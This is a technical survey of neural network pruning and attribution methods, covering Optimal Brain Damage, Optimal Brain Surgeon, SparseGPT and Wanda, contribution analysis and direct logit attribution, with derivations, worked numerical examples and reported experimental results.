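Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, trained a network whose outputs ranged from −1 to 1 on targets of −0.9 and 0.9, so that the output unit would not saturate and make the second-order estimate unreliable. The slope of their squashing function is 0.19 at an output of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99.

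### Curvature from a backward pass

The diagonal of the Hessian has only one entry per weight, and Le Cun had already derived a way to calculate it in his doctoral thesis of 1987. It works like ordinary backpropagation and starts at the output units. For the squared error (without the factor ½) on one pattern, the curvature with respect to an output unit's total input is

∂²E/∂xⱼ² = 2f′(xⱼ)² − 2(dⱼ − yⱼ) f″(xⱼ)

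Here f′ is the slope of the squashing function and f″ measures how sharply it bends. The curvature for a weight into unit j follows by multiplying with the square of the activation that the weight carries:

∂²E/∂wⱼᵢ² = ∂²E/∂xⱼ² · yᵢ²

For a unit i one layer down, the chain rule gives

∂²E/∂xᵢ² ≈ f′(xᵢ)² Σⱼ wⱼᵢ² · ∂²E/∂xⱼ² + f″(xᵢ) · ∂E/∂yᵢ

and the calculation repeats from there. Averaging over the training set gives hₖₖ. The amount of arithmetic is of the same order as for the gradient, and Reed and Marks put it at about one training epoch. For the digit network, that would have been some two and a half hours, against nearly three months for deleting each parameter in turn.

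The third formula is approximate because its sum leaves out the interactions between the units that unit i feeds. This omission doesn't affect the last hidden layer, because the squared error is a sum of separate terms, one per output unit. In earlier layers, even the curvature computed for a single weight is only approximate.

Optimal Brain Damage makes another approximation for shared weights. In the digit network, one parameter controlled 38 connections on average, and Le Cun and colleagues added up the curvatures of those connections, which again leaves out the interactions between them. If the two weights in the error (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² were a single shared parameter, deleting it would raise the error by 4, but the sum of the two curvatures gives a saliency of 2. The diagonal assumption can therefore distort the score of even a single parameter if that parameter is shared.

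Le Cun and colleagues mentioned a further simplification, the Levenberg–Marquardt approximation, which drops both terms containing f″. At the output, f″ is multiplied by the remaining error d − y, so little is lost if the network fits its data well. The curvatures that remain can never be negative. For a network with a single output y, Tresp and colleagues wrote the simplified curvature as

h ≈ 2 Σ (∂y/∂w)²

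with the sum running over the training patterns. Putting this into the saliency formula gives

s ≈ Σ (w · ∂y/∂w)²

The product in brackets is the first-order estimate of how much removing the weight changes the output on one pattern. The simplified form of OBD therefore needs no second derivatives of the network. It predicts the change in output from the slope, then squares it, as the squared error does. This is why, in the examples above, the estimate still works when the slope of the *error* vanishes, but fails when saturation makes the slope of the *output* vanish, because the saliency then vanishes too. Molchanov and colleagues' filter scores are similar, but they square the derivative of the error itself, batch by batch.

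Dropping the activation function's second derivative makes the estimate less accurate on patterns that the network gets badly wrong. Suppose the output unit that receives a contribution of 3 has a target of 0 on some pattern. Deleting the weight lowers its squared error from 0.91 to 0.25, a change of −0.66. Slope and full curvature together predict −0.59. The simplified saliency is still +0.018, because it is computed from squares and can't be negative, even when deletion reduces the error.

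### Deleting weights from a digit reader

OBD is a loop much like skeletonization, except that each round can delete several of the parameters with the lowest saliencies. The procedure doesn't specify how many. Deleted parameters stay frozen at zero, though Le Cun and colleagues also suggested shrinking parameters gradually instead of setting them to zero, or letting deleted ones adapt again. Retraining repairs the damage and brings the network back towards a minimum, where the next round of saliencies is valid.

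"Optimal Brain Damage" tests its method on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters. The training set had about 9,300 handwritten and printed digits, and the test set had another 3,350. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the training error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve didn't fit on the same plot. This was a better test of the ordering than Mozer and Smolensky's experiments, because the network did a practical task and weight magnitude was a strong baseline.

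Le Cun and colleagues also tested the size of the estimates by comparing the summed saliencies of the deleted parameters with the actual increase in error. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters, after which the actual error rose above the prediction. They gave two reasons for this. Interactions between parameters become disproportionately important as deletions accumulate, since 800 parameters have 800 curvatures of their own but form 319,600 pairs. Later deletions also involve larger weights, for which the quadratic approximation is less accurate.

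That agreement is good evidence for OBD as a pruning method, but it doesn't show whether a parameter with ten times the saliency of another matters ten times as much. The 800 parameters were the ones with the lowest saliencies, and the comparison is between totals, in which individual mistakes can cancel. The plot's logarithmic scale also makes moderate discrepancies hard to see.

With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, leaving roughly 1,100, with almost no change in the error on the training or test digits. They didn't plot the error for magnitude deletion followed by retraining, so it's unclear how much of the 60% is due to the saliencies and how much to the retraining.

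### A chart of saliencies

Le Cun and colleagues also charted the saliency of all of the about 10,000 parameters in an earlier digit-recognition network. They were surprised to find that several large groups of parameters were expendable. They removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters.

Removing the layer increased the mean squared error on the training set, the measure that defines saliency, tenfold. The error on test digits rose by only 50%, and the network misclassified fewer of them, which is what would matter to a post office. Le Cun and colleagues took this as a sign that squared error was not the best objective for the task.

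The charts also prompted other design changes, and the resulting network had 2,578 parameters. "Optimal Brain Damage" credits this interactive work with a fourfold reduction in parameters and automatic deletion with a further reduction of more than twofold. The final network was significantly faster and slightly more accurate than the original.

This is an early use of estimated removal effects to analyse a trained network. The estimates pointed to a part that nobody had suspected, and the researchers then removed it and measured the effect. They needed to measure it because a sum of saliencies over thousands of parameters is well outside the range in which they had found predicted and actual error to agree.

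### Saliency against actual deletion

Reed and Marks checked the saliencies one weight at a time. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input at its output, on ten patterns, each with a single input switched on. The network had ten inputs, three hidden units and ten outputs. They then deleted weights and plotted the actual change in error against the OBD saliency.

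In the freshly trained network, small saliencies predicted the change in error reasonably well. Reed and Marks saw a similar pattern in networks with hidden layers of 50 and 10 units. After they had partly pruned the network, the predictions got worse, even though they had retrained it and recalculated the saliencies. Deleting some weights with small saliencies then did much more harm than deleting others with larger ones.

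They explain the good start by suggesting that the assumptions matter little while a network has more weights than it needs. That fits the digit experiment, where the predictions held for the first 30% of deletions. But that experiment summed the saliencies over successive deletions, so it could not separate the effect of pruning from the effect of accumulating errors. Reed and Marks's plots do separate them, because each point is a single deletion. Interactions between weights play no part in those plots, so the quadratic assumption should account for most of the error. Some of the error may come from incomplete training, since Reed and Marks trained many of their networks only until the outputs were within a tolerance. They considered this a minor problem, because it is easy to add the slope term back in. They also warned that away from a minimum the curvature may be negative in some directions.

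Gorodkin and colleagues, one of whom was Sara Solla of the original OBD paper, asked what the saliencies in a network should look like as a group. They studied networks with one hidden layer and one output. Call a weight from an input to a hidden unit w, and the weight from that hidden unit to the output v. OBD's saliency for w is then

s = w² v² Q

where Q is an average over the training patterns. It contains the squared input and the squared slope of the hidden unit. If the inputs are independent and equally spread, and the weights follow a bell curve around zero, Q comes out nearly the same for every such weight once there are many patterns. Ranking the weights then requires no derivatives, only the product of w and v. For weights from the hidden units to the output, the saliency is proportional to v², and OBD reduces to deleting the smallest weights.

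They also derived the distribution of the saliencies' logarithms. Its shape is the same for every task, and the data only shift it to higher or lower values. They tested this on a network trained to tell whether the +1s in a ten-element string of +1s and −1s formed two or three separate clumps. The network had 40 hidden units and 481 parameters and learned from 79 strings. The saliencies of its 400 input weights, calculated by OBD's usual formula, followed the predicted distribution closely.

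This result confirms the theory of the estimates, but it doesn't show that the saliencies were right, because Gorodkin and colleagues deleted nothing in these experiments. The predicted distribution is a smooth curve with no gap between dispensable and indispensable weights, and its shape carries no information about the task. Mozer and Smolensky had hoped that a jump in the smallest score might show when to stop pruning, but an oversized network of this kind may have no such jump. Gorodkin and colleagues did not settle on a stopping rule.

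Their formula also helps explain a comparison in which methods based on derivatives did poorly. In *Pruning of Neural Networks*, Thimm and Fiesler tested five ways of choosing connections to delete on a range of data sets. One was skeletonization, with the gates on connections. Another, by Karnin, multiplies each change in a weight during training by the slope of the error along that weight, adds up the products, and scales the total to the weight's full distance from zero. Both did worse than two much simpler rules, which delete the connection with the smallest weight or the one whose signal varies least over the training set. Skeletonization and Karnin's method often left networks at least twice as large.

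Thimm and Fiesler did not test OBD because they considered second-order methods too complex to compute. They also worked with high-order perceptrons, networks without hidden units whose outputs receive both inputs and products of inputs. According to Gorodkin and colleagues' theory, a weight's saliency in a linear network without hidden units is proportional to the square of the weight, so OBD would choose much the same connections as the smallest-weight rule. The other simple rule is even closer to OBD, whose saliency in such a network is the mean square of the signal a connection carries. Thimm and Fiesler added the signal's average to the receiving unit's bias before deleting the connection, which reduces the mean square to the signal's variance. They describe this correction only for the two simple rules, which may explain part of those rules' lead.

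## The full Hessian: letting the other weights adjust

Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) uses the whole Hessian, including the interactions between weights that OBD ignores. When OBS deletes a weight, it also changes the remaining ones to limit the increase in error. Its saliency estimates the increase that remains after this adjustment, so it can be close to zero even for a weight that the network depends on. On small networks, OBS chose better weights to delete than OBD did, but the size of the Hessian made it impractical for large networks until researchers began to apply it one layer at a time.

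### Repair as a minimisation problem

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped OBD's diagonal assumption but still assumed a fully trained network and a quadratic error. A set of weight changes then raises the error by

δE ≈ ½ Σₗ Σₘ hₗₘ δwₗ δwₘ

where l and m each run over all the weights. Deleting weight k fixes only one of the changes, δwₖ = −wₖ. OBD sets all the others to zero, whereas Hassibi and Stork looked for the values that keep δE as low as possible.

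The standard way to minimise a function under a condition is to add the condition, times an unknown number λ, to the function:

½ Σₗ Σₘ hₗₘ δwₗ δwₘ + λ(δwₖ + wₖ)

Setting the derivative with respect to each δwₗ to zero gives one equation per weight. For every surviving weight, the equation is Σₘ hₗₘ δwₘ = 0, which means that the slope along that weight is zero again after the repair. For the deleted weight, the same sum equals −λ. Solving all the equations together requires the inverse of the Hessian, H⁻¹, which is the table that undoes multiplication by H:

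δwₗ = −λ [H⁻¹]ₗₖ

The deleted weight has to end at zero, so λ = wₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ. This gives the change in every weight:

δwₗ = −wₖ [H⁻¹]ₗₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ

Putting these changes back into δE gives the saliency:

Lₖ = wₖ² / (2 [H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

OBS calculates the saliency Lₖ of every weight, deletes the weight with the smallest Lₖ, and adjusts all the others by the calculated amounts. It then recalculates the inverse Hessian and repeats until the smallest Lₖ is no longer small compared with the error.

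If the weights don't interact, [H⁻¹]ₖₖ is 1/hₖₖ and Lₖ is OBD's saliency. If they do, Lₖ can be lower than OBD's saliency but never higher, because the minimisation includes the option of leaving the other weights unchanged.

### Two weights that interact

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 at the minimum, with curvatures of 1 and an interaction of 0.8. Changing them raises the error by

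δE = ½ δw₁² + ½ δw₂² + 0.8 δw₁ δw₂

Deleting the first weight and holding the other fixed raises the loss by 0.5, which is OBD's saliency. Adjusting the second weight can offset part of this increase. The inverse Hessian has diagonal entries of 2.78 and off-diagonal entries of −2.22, so OBS raises the second weight by 2.22 / 2.78 = 0.8, to 1.8. The loss then rises by only 1 / (2 × 2.78) = 0.18.

| Deletion | Actual rise in error | Sum of OBD saliencies | Sum of OBS saliencies |
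|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, the other fixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| One weight, the other adjusted | 0.18 | – | 0.18 |
| Both weights | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Deleting both weights raises the loss by 1.8, because neither remains to compensate for the other. The OBD saliencies add up to little more than half of that, and the OBS saliencies to a fifth. The OBS sum is less accurate here because each OBS saliency assumes that the other weight remains and adjusts. Applying OBS one deletion at a time does give the correct total. The first deletion raises the loss by 0.18 and leaves the other weight at 1.8. That weight's new saliency is ½ × 1.8² = 1.62, which brings the total to 1.8.

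The two methods can also disagree about which weight to delete. If a third weight of 1 has a curvature of 0.6 and no interactions, both methods give it a saliency of 0.3. OBD would delete this weight first, because it gives the other two a saliency of 0.5, while OBS would delete one of the interacting pair. Retraining after deleting the third weight wouldn't help, since the other weights can't compensate for its removal.

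### Building the inverse one pattern at a time

Inverting a table with thousands of rows looked intractable, so Hassibi and Stork built up the inverse directly. They used the simplified curvature that drops every term containing the remaining error. For a network with a single output y, let X be the column of derivatives ∂y/∂w on one training pattern. If E is half the squared error, averaged over P patterns, then

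H ≈ (1/P) Σ X Xᵀ

where X Xᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of X, and the sum runs over the patterns. Each pattern adds one such table to H, and a standard formula converts the addition into a correction to the inverse. If A is the inverse so far, the next pattern changes it to

A − (A X Xᵀ A) / (P + Xᵀ A X)

The calculation starts from a matrix with 1/α on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where α is a small constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, and takes one pass through the training set. Without α, the inverse often would not exist, because an oversized network usually has some combinations of weights that can change without affecting its outputs. The constant also slightly penalizes large weight changes, which helps keep the network in the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

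Dropping the remaining error amounts to treating the network's current outputs as its targets, so the repair preserves those outputs rather than improving them. Hassibi and Stork considered this an advantage because part of the error left after training comes from noise in the data, and a repair aimed at the original targets would start fitting that noise again.

### Tests on small networks

Hassibi and Stork's smallest test was XOR, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. They trained a network with nine weights until its error was zero, then used three methods to select one weight each for deletion. Deleting the smallest weight removed a connection to the output unit, while OBD and OBS removed two different connections to the same hidden unit. After OBS's calculated adjustment to the remaining weights, its network still had zero error. The other two networks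 could not relearn the task with further training. When Hassibi and Stork repeated the test from other starting weights, the other methods sometimes selected the correct weight, but only OBS did so every time.

The comparison was fair, because all the methods started from the same trained network and the networks pruned by the other methods could be retrained. It was also about as favourable to OBS as a test can be, because a network with only nine weights has almost none to spare, and deleting one wrong weight makes it fail. The Hessian was far from diagonal, as it was for every other problem that Hassibi and Stork examined.

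The three MONK's problems are artificial classification tasks with known logical rules. Here the comparison was with networks that other researchers had trained with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights but doesn't remove them:

| Task | Weights with weight decay | Weights after OBS | Reduction | Test accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 76% | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 62% | 100% |
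| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 90% | 97.2% |

The paper's abstract lists the reductions from largest to smallest, so readers can easily match them with the wrong tasks. The reductions show that most of the weights were unnecessary and that OBS removed them without retraining. But the networks trained with weight decay are a weak baseline for a pruning method, since nobody had tried to prune them. OBD or plain magnitude pruning might have removed many of the same weights.

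The result for NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce written English, needs a similar correction. The abstract compares the 1,560 weights left by OBS with the 18,000 of the original NETtalk. Hassibi and Stork began with a smaller network of 5,546 weights, so OBS removed 72% of the weights, not the 91% calculated from the original 18,000. They pruned the network to 2,438 weights, retrained it, and pruned it again. The error on test data fell from 5,259 to 4,701, or by about 11%. That is a good result for a practical task, but it includes the effect of retraining, and they didn't report results for another pruning method.

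Hassibi and colleagues later compared OBS with OBD. They trained a network of 64 weights to separate two overlapping categories, using 1,000 training and 1,000 test patterns. They retrained the network for 60 epochs after each OBD deletion, but not after OBS deletions. After the first few deletions, OBS had the lower training error until it had removed about 24 weights. Its error then began to rise sharply, and they suspected that the quadratic approximation had broken down. The test error fell steadily under OBS for the first 22 deletions, while under OBD it rose on average, with no clear pattern.

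They ran the same comparison on a network that controls a voltage in a photocopier. With 34 weights left, the error on test data was 0.012 after OBS and 0.023 after OBD, compared with 0.0124 for the network before pruning.

These are the fairest baselines for the larger tasks, since both methods pruned the same networks and OBD had the help of retraining. But retraining may also have hurt OBD. Hassibi and colleagues thought it made the network fit noise in the training data, so the gap in test error doesn't only reflect which weights each method deleted. The training error is better evidence of which method chose better. They argued that OBS could only have the lower training error if OBD had deleted the wrong weights, but this assumes that 60 epochs were enough to reach the new minimum, and they had found that training to an exact minimum took prohibitively long. Deleting the weights OBD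 chose and then adjusting the rest with OBS would have separated the effect of the choice from the effect of the adjustment.

Tresp and colleagues found that OBS also worked on a network they had stopped training early, when its validation error was lowest. Its test error fell further and was lowest after 17 deletions. They also tried Early Brain Surgeon, a version of OBS designed for this situation. It uses the slopes and the Hessian to estimate where the minimum of the training error lies, then applies OBS there. They abandoned it because the estimate was not very accurate.

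### The cost of a full Hessian

For n weights and P patterns, computing the inverse Hessian takes time proportional to Pn². Reed and Marks estimate that running the network with each weight deleted in turn takes time that grows at the same rate. In a network without shared weights, OBS therefore saves little time over measuring the removal effects directly. It does avoid retraining, since measuring the effects after the other weights adjust would require retraining the network once for every weight.

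The inverse also has to fit in memory. In Reed and Marks's example, the inverse for a network with 671 weights has about 449,000 entries. Hassibi and colleagues tried to save space by keeping only the five directions in which the error curves least. This reduced the computation by a factor of about ten, but it evidently discarded interactions that mattered, since it left 28, 27 and 11 weights on the three MONK's problems, where the full method left 14, 16 and 4.

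On larger networks, OBD's simplicity could outweigh its mistakes. *Pruning of a Large Network by Optimal Brain Damage and Surgeon* (1995) compares the two methods on a network that predicts which regions of DNA code for proteins. OBD did better because it could remove more weights with less computation. Prechelt, in *Comparing Adaptive and Non-Adaptive Connection Pruning With Pure Early Stopping*, called OBS "computationally very expensive" and objected that, with either method, pruning often can't undo the overfitting caused by training to the minimum.

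### One layer at a time

For a language model with seven billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, 2022) and then *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoided computing this matrix by pruning each layer separately. They measured damage as the squared change in the layer's weighted sums on some sample text, called calibration data. These sums are linear in the weights, so the damage is exactly quadratic, and the OBS formulas are exact however large the deleted weight is. Every unit in a layer receives the same inputs, so they all start with the same Hessian, which has about 17 million entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

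But when different units lose different weights, each unit needs its own inverse. SparseGPT avoids this by going through the inputs in a fixed order and adjusting only the weights on later inputs, so that all units can share one sequence of inverses. These adjustments are less effective, but Frantar and Alistarh pruned a model with 175 billion parameters in under four and a half hours on a single graphics processor. They removed 50% to 60% of its weights with little loss in its ability to predict text, whereas magnitude pruning began to harm the model at 10% and ruined it beyond 30%.

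A simpler method called Wanda scores each weight by its size times the overall strength of its input, and makes no repairs. For a linear layer this gives the same ranking as OBD. Comparing Wanda with SparseGPT is therefore much like comparing OBD with OBS, this time without retraining for either. Su and Wang (2026), in *ROSE*, did so on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The table gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which was 6.14 before pruning:

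| Weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 338,000 | 23.3 | 15.2 |
| 70% | 1,620,000 | 123.8 | 40.5 |
| 80% | 8,540,000 | 987.0 | 203.5 |

SparseGPT's advantage over Wanda grows as more weights are removed, although none of these models is much use by the time 80% are gone. Su and Wang also found that the order of deletion matters. In some layers, SparseGPT makes the most damaging deletions late, when few weights are left to compensate. Making these deletions first reduced the perplexity at 80% sparsity from 203 to 172.

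When fewer weights are removed, choosing them better can matter more than repairing the rest. Mishra (2026), in *F-WANDA*, removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B without repairing anything, and the model scored 1.1 percentage points higher than with SparseGPT on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in a third of the computing time. Mishra's method keeps more of a unit's weights if the model's error is more sensitive to the unit's input. SparseGPT doesn't take this sensitivity into account, because it is only designed to preserve each layer's output, whether or not later layers depend on it. A calculated repair is also no substitute for retraining when most of the weights are removed. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that pruning in one step is preferable at low pruning ratios, but repeated pruning with retraining does better at high ones.

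*OBS-Diff* (2025) applies the OBS calculation to diffusion models, which generate images. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) uses it to remove singular values rather than individual weights. Singular values are the strengths of the separate patterns that make up a table of weights.

### Replaceable weights and idle weights

OBD estimates the effect of deleting a weight with the other weights unchanged, while OBS estimates the effect if, as Tresp and colleagues put it, "all other weights are retrained". The OBS estimate suits pruning, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to know what the network is using.

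The earlier error (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², where deleting one weight raises the error by 1 and deleting both raises it by 4, is an extreme case. The weights could belong to two hidden units that always have the same activation and feed one output. If one weight is deleted and the other doubles, the output stays the same. OBS therefore gives each weight a saliency of practically zero, as it would an unused weight, even though each carries half the signal on every pattern.

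A high OBS saliency is less ambiguous than a low one. OBS saliency is never above OBD saliency, so, as far as the quadratic approximation holds, if deleting a weight raises the error a lot even after the other weights adjust, deleting it without that adjustment raises the error at least as much. A low OBS saliency can mean either that the network doesn't use the weight or that other weights could replace it. Comparing the two saliencies would distinguish these cases, since an unused weight has a low saliency on both measures.

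Replaceable weights are common wherever inputs are correlated. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes the OBS repair as moving the signal that the deleted connections carried onto surviving inputs that correlate with them. The surviving weights then carry signal that they didn't carry before. This complicates Hassibi and Stork's hope that a network pruned to 14 weights would be simple enough for people to recover the logical rules behind MONK 1 from it. The rules might well be correct for the task, but they would describe the repaired network, and the original may have reached the same answers differently.

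Whether a weight is replaceable also depends on the data used to calculate the Hessian. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT. When the calibration data came from C4, a collection of web text, the pruned model kept 61% of its original score on general language tasks but only 0.4% on programming. With the same amount of data, divided equally among general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics, it kept 60% of its general language score and 52% of its programming score. Averaged over four kinds of ability, the mixture improved SparseGPT's result by 19 percentage points and Wanda's by only 4. SparseGPT probably gains more because it uses the data twice, once to choose which weights to remove and again to adjust the remaining ones.

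## Activation times weight: contribution analysis

Contribution analysis multiplies a hidden unit's activation on one input pattern by its weight to an output unit. In a network with one hidden layer, the product is exactly how much the output unit's total input falls when the hidden unit's activation is set to zero. The calculation needs no derivatives and doesn't assume that the change is small. But it ignores the output unit's squashing function and any indirect paths from the hidden unit to the output. In language models, where the same product is called direct logit attribution, the indirect paths can matter more than the direct one.

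### Sanger's array of products

Sanger introduced the method in 1989. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe it, the contribution of hidden unit j to output unit k on one pattern is

cₖⱼ = wₖⱼ yⱼ sₖ

where sₖ is +1 if the target of the output unit is 1, and −1 if the target is 0. With this sign, a positive contribution always pushes the output towards its target. Sanger argued that the product is more informative than either of its factors. A weight of 5 carries a contribution of only 0.1 if the sending unit's activation is 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 carries 0.45 if the activation is 0.9.

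Each combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern has one such number, so the results form a three-dimensional array. Sanger cut this array into two-dimensional slices. A slice for one output unit is a table of hidden units by patterns, showing how much each hidden unit contributes to that output. A slice for one hidden unit is a table of output units by patterns, showing which outputs the unit affects and for which patterns. Sanger summarised each slice with principal components analysis (PCA), a method for finding a few combinations of the numbers that account for most of the variation. The network in this study was a small version of the pronunciation network NETtalk.

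### Exact for the total, silent on the output

An output unit's total input is the sum of the products wₖⱼ yⱼ, plus a bias. If the hidden units don't feed each other, setting yⱼ to zero removes one term and leaves the others unchanged. Ignoring the sign sₖ, the total therefore falls by exactly hidden unit j's contribution, and removing several hidden units lowers it by the sum of their contributions.

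The output itself is another matter. Suppose an output unit receives contributions of 3, −1.5 and 0.5, so that its total input is 2.

| Contribution removed | Total input | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 | – |
| 3 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.61 |
| −1.5 | 3.5 | 0.97 | +0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | −0.06 |

The second contribution is three times as large as the third, but removing it changes the output only 1.4 times as much, because the removal moves the unit into the flat part of the squashing function. Skeletonization's estimate of relevance starts from the same products but multiplies each by the slope of the error at that output unit, which is why it has trouble with saturation. Contribution analysis avoids this problem because it doesn't predict the error.

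### How much damage flips an output

The total input is enough, for example, when a network's outputs are meant to be close to 0 or 1, because only the total's sign matters and contributions predict it exactly. Bullinaria used contributions in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* to check whether a network depends too heavily on single units or connections.

The check matters to psychologists who imitate brain damage by deleting parts of a network. They pay special attention to double dissociations, in which one patient loses one skill but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse. Many take this pattern as evidence that the brain handles the two skills separately. But Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that random deletions in a small network can produce the pattern by accident, because each unit has such a large effect that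 it acts as its own module.

Bullinaria's measure is the ratio of one contribution to the total:

C = (contribution of one unit) / (total input, including the bias)

In the example, the ratios are 1.5, −0.75 and 0.25. A ratio above 1 means that removing the contribution changes the sign of the total and so flips the output, as when the total went from 2 to −1. A ratio above 1/N means that removing N connections with ratios that large may flip the output, since their contributions add up to more than the total. For instance, four contributions with ratios of 0.3 add up to 1.2 times the total.

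Reaching the second threshold does not guarantee that the output will flip. Random damage is unlikely to hit the N largest contributions, and it also removes negative ones, which raises the total. In the example, losing the contribution of 3 alone would flip the output, but losing both 3 and −1.5 leaves a total of 0.5, so the output does not flip.

Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units, trained on a mixture of regular and irregular mappings between ten inputs and ten outputs. In a sample of 10,000 ratios from each network, many were far above 1 in the 30-unit network, but very few were above 1 in the 100-unit network. In an earlier model by Bullinaria and Chater, every pattern depended on at least one contribution with a ratio above 1 when the network was as small as the task allowed. The share of such patterns fell to zero only above about 150 hidden units. Bullinaria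 concluded that a reasonably robust network needs tens, if not hundreds, of times the minimal number of hidden units.

That standard is hard to meet, and pruning moves a network further from it. For researchers who can't run such large networks, Bullinaria suggested multiplying all the weights by a constant such as 0.7. In a large network, deleting 30% of the hidden units at random leaves each total at about 70% of its former value, and scaling the weights has much the same effect without the random fluctuations. Scaling the weights of a small network therefore approximates the damage that a larger one would suffer.

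### Connections that skip layers

Shultz and Elman wanted to analyse networks built by cascade-correlation, a training algorithm that adds hidden units one at a time. Each new unit forms its own layer and receives connections from all the inputs and earlier hidden units. Every input and hidden unit also connects directly to the outputs. Looking only at the activations of hidden units would miss the effect of the direct connections from the inputs, which is large in these networks. Shultz and Elman therefore calculated a contribution for every connection into an output unit and put all the contributions into one table of output weights by input patterns, which also made Sanger's slices unnecessary.

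One of their tasks shows why the wider table is useful. The inputs were two integers from 0 to 9 and a third from 0 to 19, and the network had to classify the sum of the first two as greater than, less than or equal to the third. They trained three networks on 100 such problems, of which 45 had the answer "greater", 45 "less" and 10 "equal". In all three, PCA found two important components. The first separated "greater" from "less" and put "equal" in the middle, while the second separated "equal" from the other two. The hidden unit was mainly responsible for the second distinction. It didn't have to do the addition, because a unit that sums its inputs can do that anyway, so a search for addition in the hidden layer would not have found it.

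In networks of this kind, a hidden unit's contribution may also differ from the effect of removing it, because an early unit affects the output both through its own connection and through every later hidden unit that it feeds. The contribution is still the exact *direct* effect, but it leaves out the effect through later units. Suppose unit A contributes 2 to an output directly, a later unit B contributes 1, and A partly suppresses B. Removing A takes away its 2, but B's contribution might then rise to 2.5, so the total would fall by only 0.5.

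Shultz and Elman suggested that their components could help predict the results of lesions (deletions of hidden units), but they didn't carry out the lesions. If a unit is associated with the component that separates "equal" from "unequal", for example, removing it should damage that distinction.

### The dispute over signing by the target

Sanger's sign makes it easy to tell which contributions help. Shultz and Elman also used it, but came to doubt it when they analysed the two-spirals problem. In this problem, a network must learn which of two interlocking spirals a point lies on. Each spiral has 97 points, and for every point (x, y) on one spiral there is a point (−x, −y) on the other. The components they found corresponded to hourglass-shaped regions covering parts of both spirals, and none separated the two spirals, although the networks could.

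The sign alone can explain this. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, found that each point's scores on the components of the unsigned contributions were the exact negatives of its mirror image's scores. The two points have opposite targets, so Sanger's sign reverses one point's contributions and makes the pair identical. No analysis of the signed numbers could then tell the spirals apart. Similarly, on any task with two answers, the signed contributions and signed bias add up to a positive number whenever the network is right, whichever answer it gave.

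In *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) argued for dropping the sign, partly because the target plays no part in producing the output and is used only to correct errors during training. The drawback, as Shultz and Elman had already pointed out, is that an unsigned contribution doesn't show whether it helped or hindered.

But dropping the sign wasn't enough to separate the spirals. Shultz and colleagues had been applying PCA to correlations, which rescales every contribution to the same spread. A contribution is a fixed weight times a varying activation, so the rescaling cancels the size of the weight, one of the two things that distinguish a contribution from an activation. They switched to covariances, which keep the original sizes. Two components, accounting for 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance, then together separated the spirals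 for all but 22 of the 194 points.

On an easier task, a version of XOR with continuous inputs, dropping the sign helped by itself. No component had a clear role when contributions were signed, but when they were unsigned, one component separated the two answers and the others followed the two inputs. Using covariances made the component for the answers the largest. The researchers judged all these analyses by whether they revealed distinctions already known to be in the task. That is a reasonable test of clarity, but not of whether removing a unit would have the effect its components suggest.

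Bullinaria instead used the sign of the output unit's total input, so a positive contribution supports the answer the network actually gives. The two conventions agree on every pattern the network gets right and give opposite signs on the rest. If the target in the example with a total of 2 were 0, Sanger's contributions would be −3, 1.5 and −0.5, while Bullinaria's would still be 3, −1.5 and 0.5. Sanger's sign is better for finding the cause of an error, and Bullinaria's is better for predicting how robust an answer is.

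### Direct logit attribution

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a structure that suits contribution analysis. Their layers consist of attention heads and small feedforward networks called MLPs, and each of these components adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model multiplies the stream by a table of output weights, which gives a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the vectors that the components added, and uₜ holds the output weights for token t, then

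logit(t) = uₜ · a₁ + uₜ · a₂ + …

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one component. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so each term is a sum of unsigned contributions like Sanger's. A single run of the model gives all the terms. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the attention terms by head and by the prompt position the head took information from, to compare how much two parts of the prompt contribute to the next token.

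The formula leaves out normalisation. Most models rescale the stream to a standard size before applying the output weights, so removing one component changes the scale of all the others. Suppose one component adds (3, 0), another adds (0, 4), and the logit is the first entry of the stream divided by the stream's length. The length is 5, so the logit is 0.6. The second component has an attribution of zero because it adds nothing to the first entry, but removing it would reduce the length to 3 and raise the logit to 1.

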